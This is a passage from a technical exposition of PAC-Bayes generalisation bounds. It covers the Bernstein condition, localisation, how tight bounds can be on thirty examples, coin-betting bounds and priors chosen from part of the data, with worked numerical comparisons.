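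As with beta in the linear bound, the usual solution is to fix a grid of k values beforehand, which turns log(1/delta) into log(k/delta). An arithmetic grid 1, 2, ..., n adds log n. A geometric grid 1, e, e², ... up to n has only about log n values, so it adds about log log n. At n = 10,000, the arithmetic grid adds 9.2 and the geometric grid adds 2.3.

A geometric grid may miss the best lambda, but its nearest value is within a factor of sqrt(e), or 1.65, of the optimum. An error of that size raises the sum of the two lambda terms by at most 13%. For a divergence of 5 and delta = 0.05, the arithmetic grid raises the gap by 47%, compared with 14% for the geometric grid, plus at most another 13% for missing the best lambda. If the divergence is in the hundreds, either grid raises the gap only slightly. The kl and square-root forms need no grid, but they include a log(2 sqrt(n)) term instead.

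Lambda also has to grow at the right speed. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied a learner that minimises n × H(r(Q)) + w × KL(Q||P), where H is the entropy of a coin flip, w is a weight, and both terms are in bits. A fixed w corresponds to a lambda proportional to n. They proved that with any fixed w, a learner facing noisy labels can stay above the best achievable error however large n gets. With w = 1, even when a posterior with modest divergence from the prior errs only 10% of the time, the learner's error can settle arbitrarily close to 27.7% as n goes to infinity. If w instead grows like sqrt(n/(KL + log n)), where KL is the divergence of that good posterior, the excess error vanishes at a rate of 1/sqrt(n), up to logarithmic factors.

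### The Bernstein condition

On some problems a lambda proportional to n is safe, and then the oracle rate improves from 1/sqrt(n) to 1/n. The Bernstein condition describes such problems. Let h* be the predictor with the smallest risk in the family. The condition holds with constant K if, for every predictor h,

average of (loss of h - loss of h*)² ≤ K × [R(h) - R(h*)],

where the average is over new examples. A predictor that is nearly as good as h* must then have nearly the same loss as h* on almost every example. The condition fails, for instance, if the family contains a second predictor with exactly the same risk as h* that makes its mistakes elsewhere. The left side is then positive and the right side is zero, so no K is large enough.

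The simplest case where the condition holds is classification without noise, in which h* never errs. The squared difference in losses is then the loss of h, so K = 1. The condition can also hold with noise. Suppose each label is flipped with probability 10%, whatever the input, and h* always predicts the unflipped label. Where h agrees with h*, their losses are equal. Where they disagree, the squared difference is 1, and h errs 90% of the time while h* errs 10% of the time, so the extra risk of h there is 0.8. The condition therefore holds with K = 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the flipping probability could come arbitrarily close to one half on some inputs, this argument would give no finite K.

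To see where the faster rate comes from, compare the two proofs. In Catoni's bound above, the term lambda/(8n) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and it is the same for a good predictor as for a bad one. To make it vanish, lambda has to grow more slowly than n. Under the Bernstein condition, Alquier applies a different inequality to the difference between the losses of h and h*. This inequality replaces lambda/(8n) with a term proportional to the variance of that difference, which is at most K times the excess risk. With lambda = n/max(2K, 1), the term is at most half the excess risk, so one can move it to the left-hand side. This leaves, for every fixed G,

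average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior ≤ 2 × [R(G) - R(h*) + max(2K, 1) × KL(G||P)/n].

With 1,000 predictors, a uniform prior and 10% label noise, the fast inequality bounds the excess risk at n = 10,000 by 0.35 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the slower one. Below about 345 examples, the fast inequality gives the larger bound because its constants are worse.

For the Gaussian model, Alquier now narrows the posterior to s = sqrt(d)/n, so the allowance for noise also falls like 1/n and the resulting rate is d log n/n. Weaker versions of the condition, in which the right-hand side is K times the excess risk to the power 1/κ, give rates of n^(-κ/(2κ-1)). This rate is 1/n at κ = 1 and n^(-2/3) at κ = 2, and it approaches 1/sqrt(n) as κ grows.

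These rates describe how fast the learner improves, and the bound it can compute may shrink more slowly. With 10% label noise, the empirical risk r(Q) stays near 10%, so the term sqrt(2 r(Q) B) in the Tolstikhin–Seldin bound falls like 1/sqrt(n) even if the learner approaches the best predictor like 1/n. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj, 2019) narrowed this gap by replacing r(Q) under the root with a term that vanishes when the learner is stable enough on its data.

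### Localisation

The log n in d log n/n comes from the prior. A prior that covers the whole space of weights gives very little probability to the region where the posterior ends up, and that region shrinks as n grows. Catoni's localisation uses a prior that also concentrates as n grows. Its density is proportional to p(h) × exp(-beta R(h)), which favours predictors with low risk, and beta grows in proportion to n. This prior is valid because it depends on the true risk, not on the sample. The learner can't compute it, but an oracle inequality doesn't require the prior to be computable.

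If risk rises quadratically around the best weights and the original prior is nearly flat there, the tilted prior is roughly Gaussian with variance proportional to 1/beta, and the Gibbs posterior has variance proportional to 1/lambda. With beta = lambda/4, the prior's variance is four times the posterior's at every sample size, so the width part of the divergence doesn't grow with n. It equals (d/2) × (1/4 - 1 + log 4), or 0.32 per weight, which is 32 for 100 weights. With a fixed prior and a posterior of width σ/sqrt(n), the width part grows with n and reaches 411 for 100 weights at n = 10,000.

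Alquier's simplified version states the localised guarantee in terms of Catoni's dimension D, the largest value, over all beta, of beta times the average excess risk under the tilted prior. In the quadratic example, D is about half the number of weights. Under the Bernstein condition, the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most 12 D max(2K, 1)/n, with no logarithm. Without localisation, it is at most 2 D max(2K, 1) × log(e n/(D max(2K, 1)))/n.

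The factor of 12 is the price. For D = 50 and labels without noise, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| n | Without localisation | With localisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% | 120% |
| 14,800 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20% | 0.12% |

Alquier did not try to optimise the constants, and the crossover would come earlier with Catoni's, which are better. But Catoni (2006), in *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning*, also warned that his more elaborate bounds usually improve on simpler ones only asymptotically and are looser on small samples. Whether a sample is small depends on the ratio of examples to model complexity, which is roughly the number of parameters. He suspected that people working with images, speech or DNA would meet small samples more often than large ones, and advised them to try the simplest bounds first. Catoni also proved an empirical version, which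 tilts the prior by the empirical risk and adds some extra terms, but Alquier knew of no application of it to neural networks.

Localisation has been more useful for proving optimal rates. *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (Flynn, 2025) applies it to fitting a smooth function to noisy measurements at fixed inputs. In the ordinary bound, each direction that the data can inform contributes (1/2) × log(1 + ηv) to the divergence, where η is a learning rate and v is the strength of that direction, which can grow in proportion to n. The paper instead uses as its prior a Gibbs distribution with a smaller learning rate β. Each contribution then becomes (1/2) × log((1 + ηv)/(1 + βv)), which never exceeds (1/2) × log(η/β), however large v gets. This removes the extra logarithm and gives the best possible rates for the problem.

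### What "logarithmic convergence" can mean

The rates above contain log n as a factor multiplying 1/n, which slows them only slightly. Between a thousand and a million examples, log n/n falls from 0.0069 to 0.000014. A bound proportional to 1/log n would shrink much more slowly. Over the same range, 1/log n falls only from 0.145 to 0.072, and halving it again would take a trillion examples.

The word "logarithmic" is also used in ways unrelated to the rate. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) follows the convention that a bound counts as "high-probability" if it depends on delta only through log(1/delta). Maurer describes his improvement as halving the logarithmic dependence on the sample size, by which he means the log term in the numerator. The bound still divides that term by n.

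In the standard theorems for independent data and bounded losses, the square-root bound shrinks as slowly as 1/log n only if the divergence grows almost as fast as n, like n/(log n)². *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* proves a result in which the 1/log n rate appears as a limit. The paper assumes independent examples from one distribution and splits the sample into blocks. Its bounds use the divergence between the prior and the learner's output distribution given one block, averaged over all the other blocks. They control the gap between risk and empirical risk averaged over samples, and they can be informative even for deterministic learners, where the ordinary divergence is infinite.

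Suppose a learner returns the mean of n draws from a Gaussian with variance 1. Given any single draw, the mean is still random because the other draws vary. If the prior is the distribution of the mean itself, the divergence between the mean's distribution given one draw and the prior is about 1/(2n) on average, and these divergences sum to about 1/2 over all n draws. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is then at most about 1/(2 sqrt(n)), which is 0.05 at n = 100.

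The paper then constructs an example showing that a high-probability version of such a bound cannot, in general, both keep the usual log(1/delta) dependence and vanish faster than 1/log n whenever the average version vanishes like 1/sqrt(n). This limits one proposed extension of PAC-Bayes bounds but does not slow down the standard ones, whose divergence uses the whole sample.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

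All of these calculations assume that the divergence grows slowly, but some measurements on neural networks in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) suggested that it may not. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training images correctly with a margin of at least 10 between the correct digit's score and the next highest.

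As the number of training images, n, increased, test error fell like n^(-0.43). But the distance of the weights from their random starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) grew like n. Two published bounds that multiply such quantities together, one of them derived by a PAC-Bayes argument, grew at least as fast as n^0.68 even though test error was falling.

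The growth in distance alone would make a Gaussian PAC-Bayes bound shrink slowly. If the prior is centred on the starting weights and has a fixed width, the distance part of the KL divergence grows like the square of the distance, or n^0.8. KL/n then falls like n^(-0.2), and the gap in the square-root bound like n^(-0.1). Halving that gap would take 1,024 times as much data, while the test error would fall by a factor of about 20. Choosing another fixed centre may not help, because when Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting point on two independent samples, the distance between their final weights grew in a similar way. The prior can widen with n, since n is known in advance, but then the width part of the divergence grows unless the posterior widens too.

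Their results depended on the training set-up. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and their paper did not rule out that explicit regularisation would help. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), kept the milder conclusion that such bounds can be poor at reflecting the fact that more data improves generalisation.

In response, Valle-Pérez and Louis listed correct scaling with n among seven requirements for a theory of generalisation, and proposed a PAC-Bayes bound to meet it. The bound depends on the probability, a, that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. As before, the posterior that keeps only the predictors that fit has divergence log(1/a). They proved that if test error falls as a power of n, the bound is optimal up to a constant for large n.

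Each new example removes the surviving predictors that get it wrong. If a fraction e of them do, log(1/a) rises by -log(1 - e), which is close to e when e is small, so the divergence is about the sum of these fractions over all the examples. If error falls like n^(-0.43), this sum divided by n is about 1.75 times the current error, and the ratio stays the same as n grows. The approximation is less accurate if the mistakes are concentrated on a few hard examples that most survivors get wrong. In tests on 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound followed the learning curves well enough to estimate their exponents.

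Later work found that many measures are sensitive to details of training that hardly affect test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer network on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing and tracked the path norm, a measure of weight size that other researchers have used in generalisation bounds. With one optimiser, the path norm fell steadily as data were added. With another at the same learning rate, it started about a million times smaller and moved up and down. When they cut the second optimiser's learning rate by a factor of ten, the path norm rose to at least its scale under the first optimiser, then fell by a factor of about 10,000 as data were added. So the growth that Nagarajan and Kolter measured probably reflects their training procedure as well as the bounds.

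Zhang and Louis also tested a PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights. It was much less sensitive to the optimiser, but its learning curves were almost identical for three datasets of very different difficulty, even though the networks' errors fell at clearly different speeds. The bound based on the probability *a* ranked the datasets correctly and followed the slopes of their error curves. However, it uses a Gaussian-process approximation that ignores how the network was trained, so it can't reflect improvements from the training procedure.

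## How tight can a bound be with thirty data points?

Convergence rates ignore constants and logarithms, but at small n these make up much of the bound. At n = 30 and delta = 0.05, for example, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is never below 16%. A learner with so little data can also spare few examples for a test set. Foong and colleagues therefore studied samples of about 30 to 60 examples, asking how tight a PAC-Bayes bound could become and whether it could beat a test-set bound.

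### Three errors in thirty

Suppose a classifier fixed in advance makes 3 errors on 30 examples. If the prior and the posterior both put all their mass on this classifier, the KL divergence is zero. The PAC-Bayes bound then bounds the classifier's true error, as a test-set bound does, so we can compare the two directly.

Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* recommends the binomial tail bound. For a classifier that makes 3 errors on 30 test points, this is the largest true error rate at which it would make 3 or fewer errors with probability at least delta. With delta = 0.05, the bound is 23.9%. It leaves no room for a tighter test-set bound for losses of 0 or 1, because when the true error rate is large enough, it fails on almost exactly a fraction delta of samples.

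The **Chernoff bound** replaces the exact binomial probability with a simpler upper limit, exp(-n kl(k/n, p)), where k is the number of errors. Setting this equal to delta gives

kl(k/n, p) ≤ log(1/delta)/n,

and the largest p that satisfies it here is 28.2%. A classifier with that error rate would make 3 or fewer errors only 1.6% of the time, so the Chernoff bound uses about a third of the failure probability it is allowed. In exchange, it also covers losses between 0 and 1. When there are no errors, the two bounds are identical, because the probability of no errors is (1 - p)^n, which is exactly exp(-n kl(0, p)). Both then give 9.5%.

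The PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives 36.1%. With zero divergence, it differs from the Chernoff bound only by the log(2 sqrt(n)) term, which has the same effect as dividing delta by 2 sqrt(30), or about 11. A small part of the gap arises because Maurer rounds an exact sum, about 7.5 at n = 30, up to 2 sqrt(n). Using the exact sum lowers the bound to 35.0%.

The table adds a sample of 60,000 with the same 10% error rate.

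| Bound | 3 errors in 30 | 6,000 errors in 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 23.9% | 10.2% |
| Chernoff | 28.2% | 10.3% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 36.1% | 10.5% |

The log term adds 8 percentage points at n = 30 and 0.2 at n = 60,000. It matters even less when the divergence is large, as it was for the MNIST network with 1.2 million weights.

### The generic theorem

To see whether another comparison function could close the gap at n = 30, we need the generic theorem that Germain, Bégin and their co-authors derived from the four-step proof. For any convex comparison function Δ, with probability at least 1 - delta, for all Q,

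Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(I(n)/delta)]/n.

Here I(n) is the moment from the last step of the proof, taken at the worst possible risk p:

I(n) = largest value over p of the sum over k of (n choose k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(n-k) × exp(n Δ(k/n, p)).

A function that rises steeply as the risk moves away from the empirical risk rules out more values of the risk, but it also has a larger moment. The familiar bounds balance these two effects differently.

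| Comparison function Δ(q, p) | Moment I(n) | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| t(p - q), with t fixed | at most exp(n t²/8) | Catoni's bound with lambda = tn |
| 2(p - q)² | at most 2 sqrt(n) | Square-root bound |
| kl(q, p) | at most 2 sqrt(n) | PAC-Bayes-kl bound |
| -log(1 - p(1 - exp(-c))) - cq, with c fixed | exactly 1 | Catoni's tighter bound |

The moment in the last row is 1 because two factors cancel. The average of exp(-ck) over a binomial count k is (1 - p(1 - exp(-c)))^n, and the logarithm in the comparison function contributes the reciprocal of this. Solving for the risk gives

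R(Q) ≤ [1 - exp(-c r(Q) - (KL(Q||P) + log(1/delta))/n)]/(1 - exp(-c)).

One must choose c before seeing the data, as with beta in the linear bound. The choice makes a large difference in the example with 3 errors in 30.

| c | 0.5 | 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the risk | 35.4% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 40.1% |

The best value, 1.26, reproduces the Chernoff bound because Catoni's function is tangent to the kl function. For a fixed p, kl(q, p) is a convex curve in q, and each value of Catoni's parameter gives a straight line that touches the curve at one point. Near that point, Catoni's bound is as good as a kl bound without its log term, and further away it is worse. The kl curve is the maximum of all these lines, and the kl bound has the log(2 sqrt(n)) term because it doesn't require choosing one beforehand. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* shows this by deriving from the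 kl bound a Catoni bound that holds for all values of its parameter simultaneously and includes the log term.

We can choose c from a grid, as with beta and lambda. With the five values 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the bound is 34.4%, slightly tighter than the kl bound.

### The best possible comparison function

Foong and colleagues proved that for one fixed dataset, prior and posterior, no convex comparison function gives a tighter bound than the best Catoni bound. The core of the proof is an inequality that holds for every convex Δ:

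Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q, p) + log(I(n))/n.

A convex function is the upper envelope of the planes that lie below it, so it is enough to check the inequality for one such plane, aq + bp - d. Because Δ is at least as high as the plane, its moment is at least the plane's moment, which has a simple form. For a predictor with risk p, it is exp(n(bp - d)) × (1 - p + p exp(a))^n. Taking logarithms, dividing by n and rearranging gives

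bp - d ≤ log(I(n))/n - log(1 - p + p exp(a)).

Adding aq to both sides shows that the plane's height at (q, p) is at most log(I(n))/n + aq - log(1 - p + p exp(a)). The largest value of aq - log(1 - p + p exp(a)) over all a is kl(q, p), which proves the inequality.

By the inequality, any p that satisfies kl(q, p) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(1/delta)]/n also satisfies the bound built from Δ. Every generic bound is therefore at least as large as the **shortened kl bound**, which is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its log(2 sqrt(n)) term. The Catoni line that touches the kl curve at the right point reaches this limit, but if the empirical risk is zero, it does so only as c goes to infinity.

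This result doesn't directly give a valid bound, because the right c depends on the empirical risk and the divergence, while the comparison function must be fixed before seeing the data. But the shortened bound is a lower limit on any generic bound for every dataset, so its average over datasets is also a lower limit on the generic bound's average.

Nobody has proved that the shortened bound is valid for every posterior. It is valid in the three-errors example, because there it is the Chernoff bound. It is also valid when the posterior puts all its mass on one predictor from a countable list, because it then reduces to the union bound with unequal shares of delta, known as the Occam's razor bound. It remains unproved for posteriors that spread their mass and depend on the data.

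Foong and colleagues tested how closely a comparison function fixed in advance could approach the limit by training a small neural network, constrained to be convex, to act as one. They used n = 30 and delta = 0.1, and assumed the data produce one of two outcomes with equal probability. In one test the outcomes were an empirical risk of 2% with a divergence of 1, and 5% with a divergence of 2. The best values of c for these outcomes are 2.24 and 1.84, so a single Catoni bound with c near 2 was almost optimal.

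In another test the outcomes were 30% with a divergence of 1 and 40% with a divergence of 50. Their best values of c are about 1.0 and 4.4, so no single value suits both. The trained function again came close to the shortened bound, which averages 75.7%. Foong and colleagues report that even the PAC-Bayes-kl bound beat every Catoni bound, but their ranking leaves Catoni bounds above 100% uncapped. If they are capped at 100%, the Catoni bound with c near 1 averages 76.6%, which is tighter than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound's 79.5%.

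### Why kl is the natural choice

*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) explains where kl comes from and extends the result beyond losses between 0 and 1. It assumes that a known family of distributions limits how heavy the loss's tails can be. The best comparison function is then the family's Cramér function, which describes how quickly the probability of a misleading sample average falls as n grows. For bounded losses the Cramér function is kl, because the probability that a classifier with risk p has a sample error rate of q or lower (with q below p) falls roughly like exp(-n kl(q, p)). For losses with Gaussian tails of variance σ² it is (q - p)²/(2σ²), and for losses with Poisson tails it is p - q + q log(q/p).

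They also show that the log term is a cost of demanding high probability. If we only want a bound on the risk averaged over samples, the best bound has no log term at all:

kl(average empirical risk, average risk) ≤ average KL(Q||P)/n.

This is of limited use to someone who has a single sample of 30 examples and wants to know about the predictor trained on it.

### An experiment on one-dimensional data

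Foong and colleagues then compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on a problem simple enough that they could optimise almost everything. Each task was to classify points on a line into two classes. They drew a random smooth function and set each point's true label by whether the function was above a threshold there.

They trained a learning algorithm for each kind of bound instead of choosing one by hand. A neural network took a dataset as input and returned a Gaussian prior and posterior over a classifier's weights. They trained it on 80,000 tasks to minimise the average bound, then measured the bounds on 1,024 new tasks with delta = 0.1. These bounds are valid because the new tasks played no part in the training. For the test-set bounds, they trained a similar network to minimise the average test error.

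They also varied the share of the data used to build the prior from 0 to 0.8, and computed the PAC-Bayes bound on the rest. For the test-set bounds, they used the same share for training. Strictly, picking the best share afterwards requires a union bound, which they left out because they only wanted to compare the methods.

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest. A Catoni bound with a learned c, a bound with a learned convex comparison function and the shortened kl bound gave nearly identical results, so a better comparison function would barely have tightened the bound on these tasks. When 40% of the data was used to learn the prior, the Catoni and learned bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. But the binomial tail bound, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest.

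The predictor with the tightest guarantee had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictor with a prior share of 0.4. The test-set method trains on only 12 of the 30 examples, whereas the PAC-Bayes posterior can use all 30.

### What a practitioner should infer

With 30 examples, a prior has to be very good for a PAC-Bayes bound to be tighter than a test-set bound. Suppose a learner trains on 12 examples and makes no errors on the other 18. At delta = 0.1, the binomial tail bound on its error rate is 12.0%. The kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound on all 30 examples, also with no errors, is 14.5% even if the divergence is zero. Without the ln(2√n) term, it would be below 12.0% only if the divergence were below 1.54. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a subset of predictors, the prior must have given that subset at least 21% of its mass before any data were seen.

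Foong and colleagues got priors this good, and chose c, by training on 80,000 related tasks, which someone with a single small dataset can't do. Langford had already found that test-set bounds were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of around 145 examples.

Anyone who mainly needs a guarantee on a classifier's error rate should hold out some data and use the binomial tail bound. This bound is also better than the common rule of adding two standard deviations to the test error. Langford points out that when the test error is zero, that rule gives an interval of zero width, however few test examples there were. If the predictor's accuracy matters more than the guarantee, it may be better to train on all the data and accept a weaker guarantee from a PAC-Bayes bound. The blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* similarly recommends test-set methods for judging a predictor and training-set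 bounds for understanding learning and designing algorithms.

The shortened kl bound is a useful diagnostic for those who do use PAC-Bayes. If a valid bound is close to it, another comparison function would not help much, and further improvement has to come from the prior, the posterior or a different kind of proof. The shortened bound should not be reported as a guarantee, because nobody has proved it valid in general.

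### Bounds from betting

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, by Kyoungseok Jang and colleagues, uses a different kind of proof, based on a gambler who starts with one unit of money and suspects that a predictor's risk is not μ. Before each example, the gambler bets a fixed fraction λ of the current wealth on whether the loss X will be above or below μ, with a negative λ meaning below. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(X - μ).

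If the risk is μ, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth is at least 1/delta after n examples is then at most delta. So if the wealth gets that high, we can reject μ. The values we don't reject form a confidence interval.

The PAC-Bayes version applies this to every predictor at once. With probability at least 1 - delta, for all Q,

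average under Q of [largest log wealth over λ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log(c sqrt(n)/delta),

where c is now a constant unrelated to Catoni's. The bound on R(Q) is the largest average risk consistent with this inequality. The sqrt(n) appears because the inequality uses the best λ in hindsight, which a real gambler could not have known. The method therefore doesn't remove the log term.

For losses of 0 or 1, the best λ gives a log wealth of exactly n kl(r(h), R(h)), so the comparison function is kl again. The betting bound can be tighter because it keeps the average under Q outside the kl, which avoids Jensen's inequality. Suppose Q = P, n = 30 and delta = 0.05, and half of the predictors make no errors while the other half make 6. With c = 2, the betting bound is 32.7% and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 36.1%. The two bounds are equal if every predictor in the mixture has the same empirical risk.

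The improvement can be much larger for graded losses. If the loss is exactly 0.3 on all 30 examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 59.7% and the betting bound is 41.5%, because the gambler's wealth reflects that the losses never vary. Jang and colleagues show that loosening their inequality yields the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and the variance-based bound of Tolstikhin and Seldin, up to constants inside the logarithm. One can therefore use whichever of the two is tighter without splitting delta between them.

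The paper also reports bounds that are often non-vacuous with a single example, but only in the strict sense that they are below 100%. After one example with zero loss, at delta = 0.05 and c = 2, the bound on the risk is 97.5%.

The betting bound also has a more practical advantage for small samples. It holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so a researcher can compute it after each new example and stop collecting data once it is low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary bound. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives versions of the PAC-Bayes-kl and other classical bounds with the same property.

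### Two open problems

Foong and colleagues left two problems open. The first was whether, for any distribution over datasets, some comparison function achieves the shortened kl bound on average, which would make the shortened bound valid. The second was to find a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial tail bound when the posterior equals the prior. Generic bounds can't do this, because in that case they can at best match the Chernoff bound.

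The first problem is related to an older one, whether the log term can be removed. Langford conjectured in 2002 that it could, and Maurer wrote in 2004 that removing it, if possible at all, would need a completely different approach from his proof. Earlier researchers had already reduced or eliminated the term by multiplying the divergence by a constant greater than one. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives bounds of this kind that replace log n with roughly log log n but multiply the divergence by e, or 2.72. At n = 30 the reduction relative to the log(2 sqrt(n)) term is only about 0.7, which is smaller than the increase for any divergence. Even at n = 60,000, the change tightens the bound only if the divergence is below about 2.

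Hellström and Guedj still list it as an open question whether the log term can be reduced to a constant. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, also call the problem open, but they remove the term in a special case. They replace the usual change of measure with an inequality that limits how likely an event can be under the posterior, given its probability under the prior. With a finite set of predictors, a uniform prior and a posterior on a single predictor, the log(2 sqrt(n)) term disappears. The resulting bound, however, is the Occam's razor bound, which the union bound already gives. For other priors, their bound contains the smallest prior probability of any predictor, so it loses the benefit of giving promising predictors more weight.

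In October 2026, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* still stated the standard bound with log(2 sqrt(n)), so both problems appear to remain unsolved. Solving the first would lower the bound by up to 8 points in the three-errors example, and solving the second by another 4. Neither solution would matter much at n = 60,000, where the divergence usually dominates.

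## What is gained by letting some of the data choose the prior?

When the divergence dominates a bound, we can tighten the bound by choosing a prior closer to the posterior. The prior must be independent of the data used to compute the bound, but it may depend on any other data. Few learners have a second dataset for choosing a prior, so they usually split the one they have.

### How the split works

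Suppose a learner has n examples in total. (In this section n counts the whole sample, although the bound uses only part of it.) The learner sets aside m examples and builds the prior P from them, usually by training a model on them and centring a Gaussian on its weights. The learner then trains the posterior Q on all n examples, including the m behind the prior. Finally, we compute the bound on the other n - m examples:

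kl(r'(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(2 sqrt(n - m)/delta)]/(n - m),

where r'(Q) is the empirical risk on those n - m examples alone.

The posterior can be trained on all n examples, including the m used to choose the prior P. Once we fix those m examples, P is a fixed distribution and the other n - m examples are still independent draws, so the four steps of the proof apply unchanged. The resulting bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, including those that depend on every example.

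Choosing the prior on some of the data leaves fewer examples for the bound, so its denominator is smaller. In the earlier Gaussian case, with a divergence of 181, no training errors and delta = 0.05, the kl bound is 9.0% at n = 2,000. If half of the data is used to choose the prior, the bound improves only if the divergence falls below 87, less than half of its original value. If it falls to 20, the bound is 2.7%.

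Choosing the prior from data is much less likely to tighten the bound on small samples, because the log term is also divided by the smaller number of remaining examples. With n = 30, a divergence of 5 and no errors, the bound is 29.3%. Using 15 of the examples to choose the prior lowers the bound only if the divergence drops below 0.15, and even a divergence of zero would lower it only to 28.5%.

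### When the sacrifice pays

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) credits Matthias Seeger with the first use of the split. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2007) applied it to support vector machines, which are linear classifiers in a very high-dimensional space. The standard bound for these machines uses a Gaussian prior centred on the origin. The 2007 paper instead trained a machine on part of the data and moved the prior's centre in the direction of that machine's weight vector.

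They used the data to choose the prior's direction, but had to fix its distance from the origin beforehand. They tried a single distance of 1, and then ten distances between 1 and 100, which adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the divergence. The table shows their average bounds when they used half of the training data to choose the prior. The training data were 80% of each dataset, and the test errors are for the ten-distance version.

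| Dataset (examples) | No split | Split, one distance | Split, ten distances | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569) | 33.4% | 39.8% | 30.6% | 7.2% |
| Image segmentation (2,310) | 25.4% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| Waveform (5,000) | 19.8% | 22.2% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| Ringnorm (7,400) | 21.2% | 26.5% | 10.9% | 2.6% |

With only one distance for the prior, splitting the data made every bound worse, probably because the posterior's centre was much further out. If that centre is at distance 10 in exactly the prior's direction, moving the prior from the origin to distance 1 lowers the divergence only from 50 to 40.5, while halving the sample doubles the weight of each remaining unit. With ten distances to choose from, some prior is close to the posterior, and the bound improved slightly on the smallest dataset and by a large amount on the largest.

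The bounds were less good at choosing a model. On the image data, picking the machine's settings by the lowest bound gave a test error of 5.6%, compared with 2.4% for ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison on five datasets with delta = 0.01. The split helped on four, cutting the bound for handwritten digits from 14.8% to 8.8%. On the fifth, the Pima dataset of 768 examples, it raised the bound from 39.0% to 41.1%. Neither Pima bound is useful, because always guessing the more common class is wrong only 34.9% of the time.

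They also found that bounds with learned priors fell faster as the training set grew, despite the smaller denominator. Changing the learner lowered the bound for the digits further, from 8.8% to 3.7%. A support vector machine normally keeps its weight vector short, but their "prior SVM" keeps it close to the prior's centre.

### The best prior that ignores the sample

A learner who knew the data distribution could choose a much better prior than a Gaussian around the origin. Dziugaite and colleagues asked how good the best such prior could be, and whether a prior built from data could beat it. They used the linear bound because its average over samples depends on the prior only through the average divergence between the posterior and the prior.

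A learning rule turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S). For a fixed rule, the average divergence is smallest when the prior is the average of Q(S) over all the samples the learner might have drawn. This is the **oracle prior**, which John Langford and Avrim Blum proposed in 2003 for the case of zero training error. If the rule returns predictor A on 90% of samples and predictor B on the other 10%, the oracle prior gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average divergence is then 0.9 log(1/0.9) + 0.1 log 10 = 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a uniform prior.

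The divergence doesn't reach zero because the posterior varies from sample to sample while the prior stays the same. The average divergence that remains is the mutual information, I, between the sample and the learner's output, which measures how much the output reveals about the sample. No prior chosen independently of the sample can have a smaller average divergence for this learning rule.

Now let the prior depend on m of the examples. The best choice is then the average posterior over all samples that contain those m examples, the **data-dependent oracle prior**. Its average divergence, I', measures how much the output reveals about the other n - m examples to someone who already knows the m. Dziugaite and colleagues proved that this prior gives a lower average bound exactly when

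I/n - I'/(n - m) > 2(1 - beta) × bias + log(1/delta) × m/(n(n - m)).

(The last term has n - m in place of n in their proposition, but their proof gives n.) The left side is the reduction in divergence per example. The bias is the average empirical risk on the remaining n - m examples minus that on all n. The last term is the increase from dividing log(1/delta) by a smaller number.

If the learner picks the m examples at random, the bias is zero, but the left side is never positive on average. Because the examples are independent, knowing some of them never reduces the information that another shares with the output. So m random examples account for at most a fraction m/n of I, and I'/(n - m) is at least I/n.

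A random split thus can't beat the oracle prior in the linear bound, but it helps in practice because nobody has the oracle prior. A split can beat the oracle prior only if some examples affect the output more than others and those examples are used to choose the prior.

### A hundred noisy examples

Dziugaite and colleagues built a problem with this property by modifying an example of Nagarajan and Kolter's. A linear classifier must separate two equally common classes, labelled +1 and -1. Each input has a few signal directions, which contain a fixed vector u multiplied by the label, and 1,000 noise directions, which contain small random numbers.

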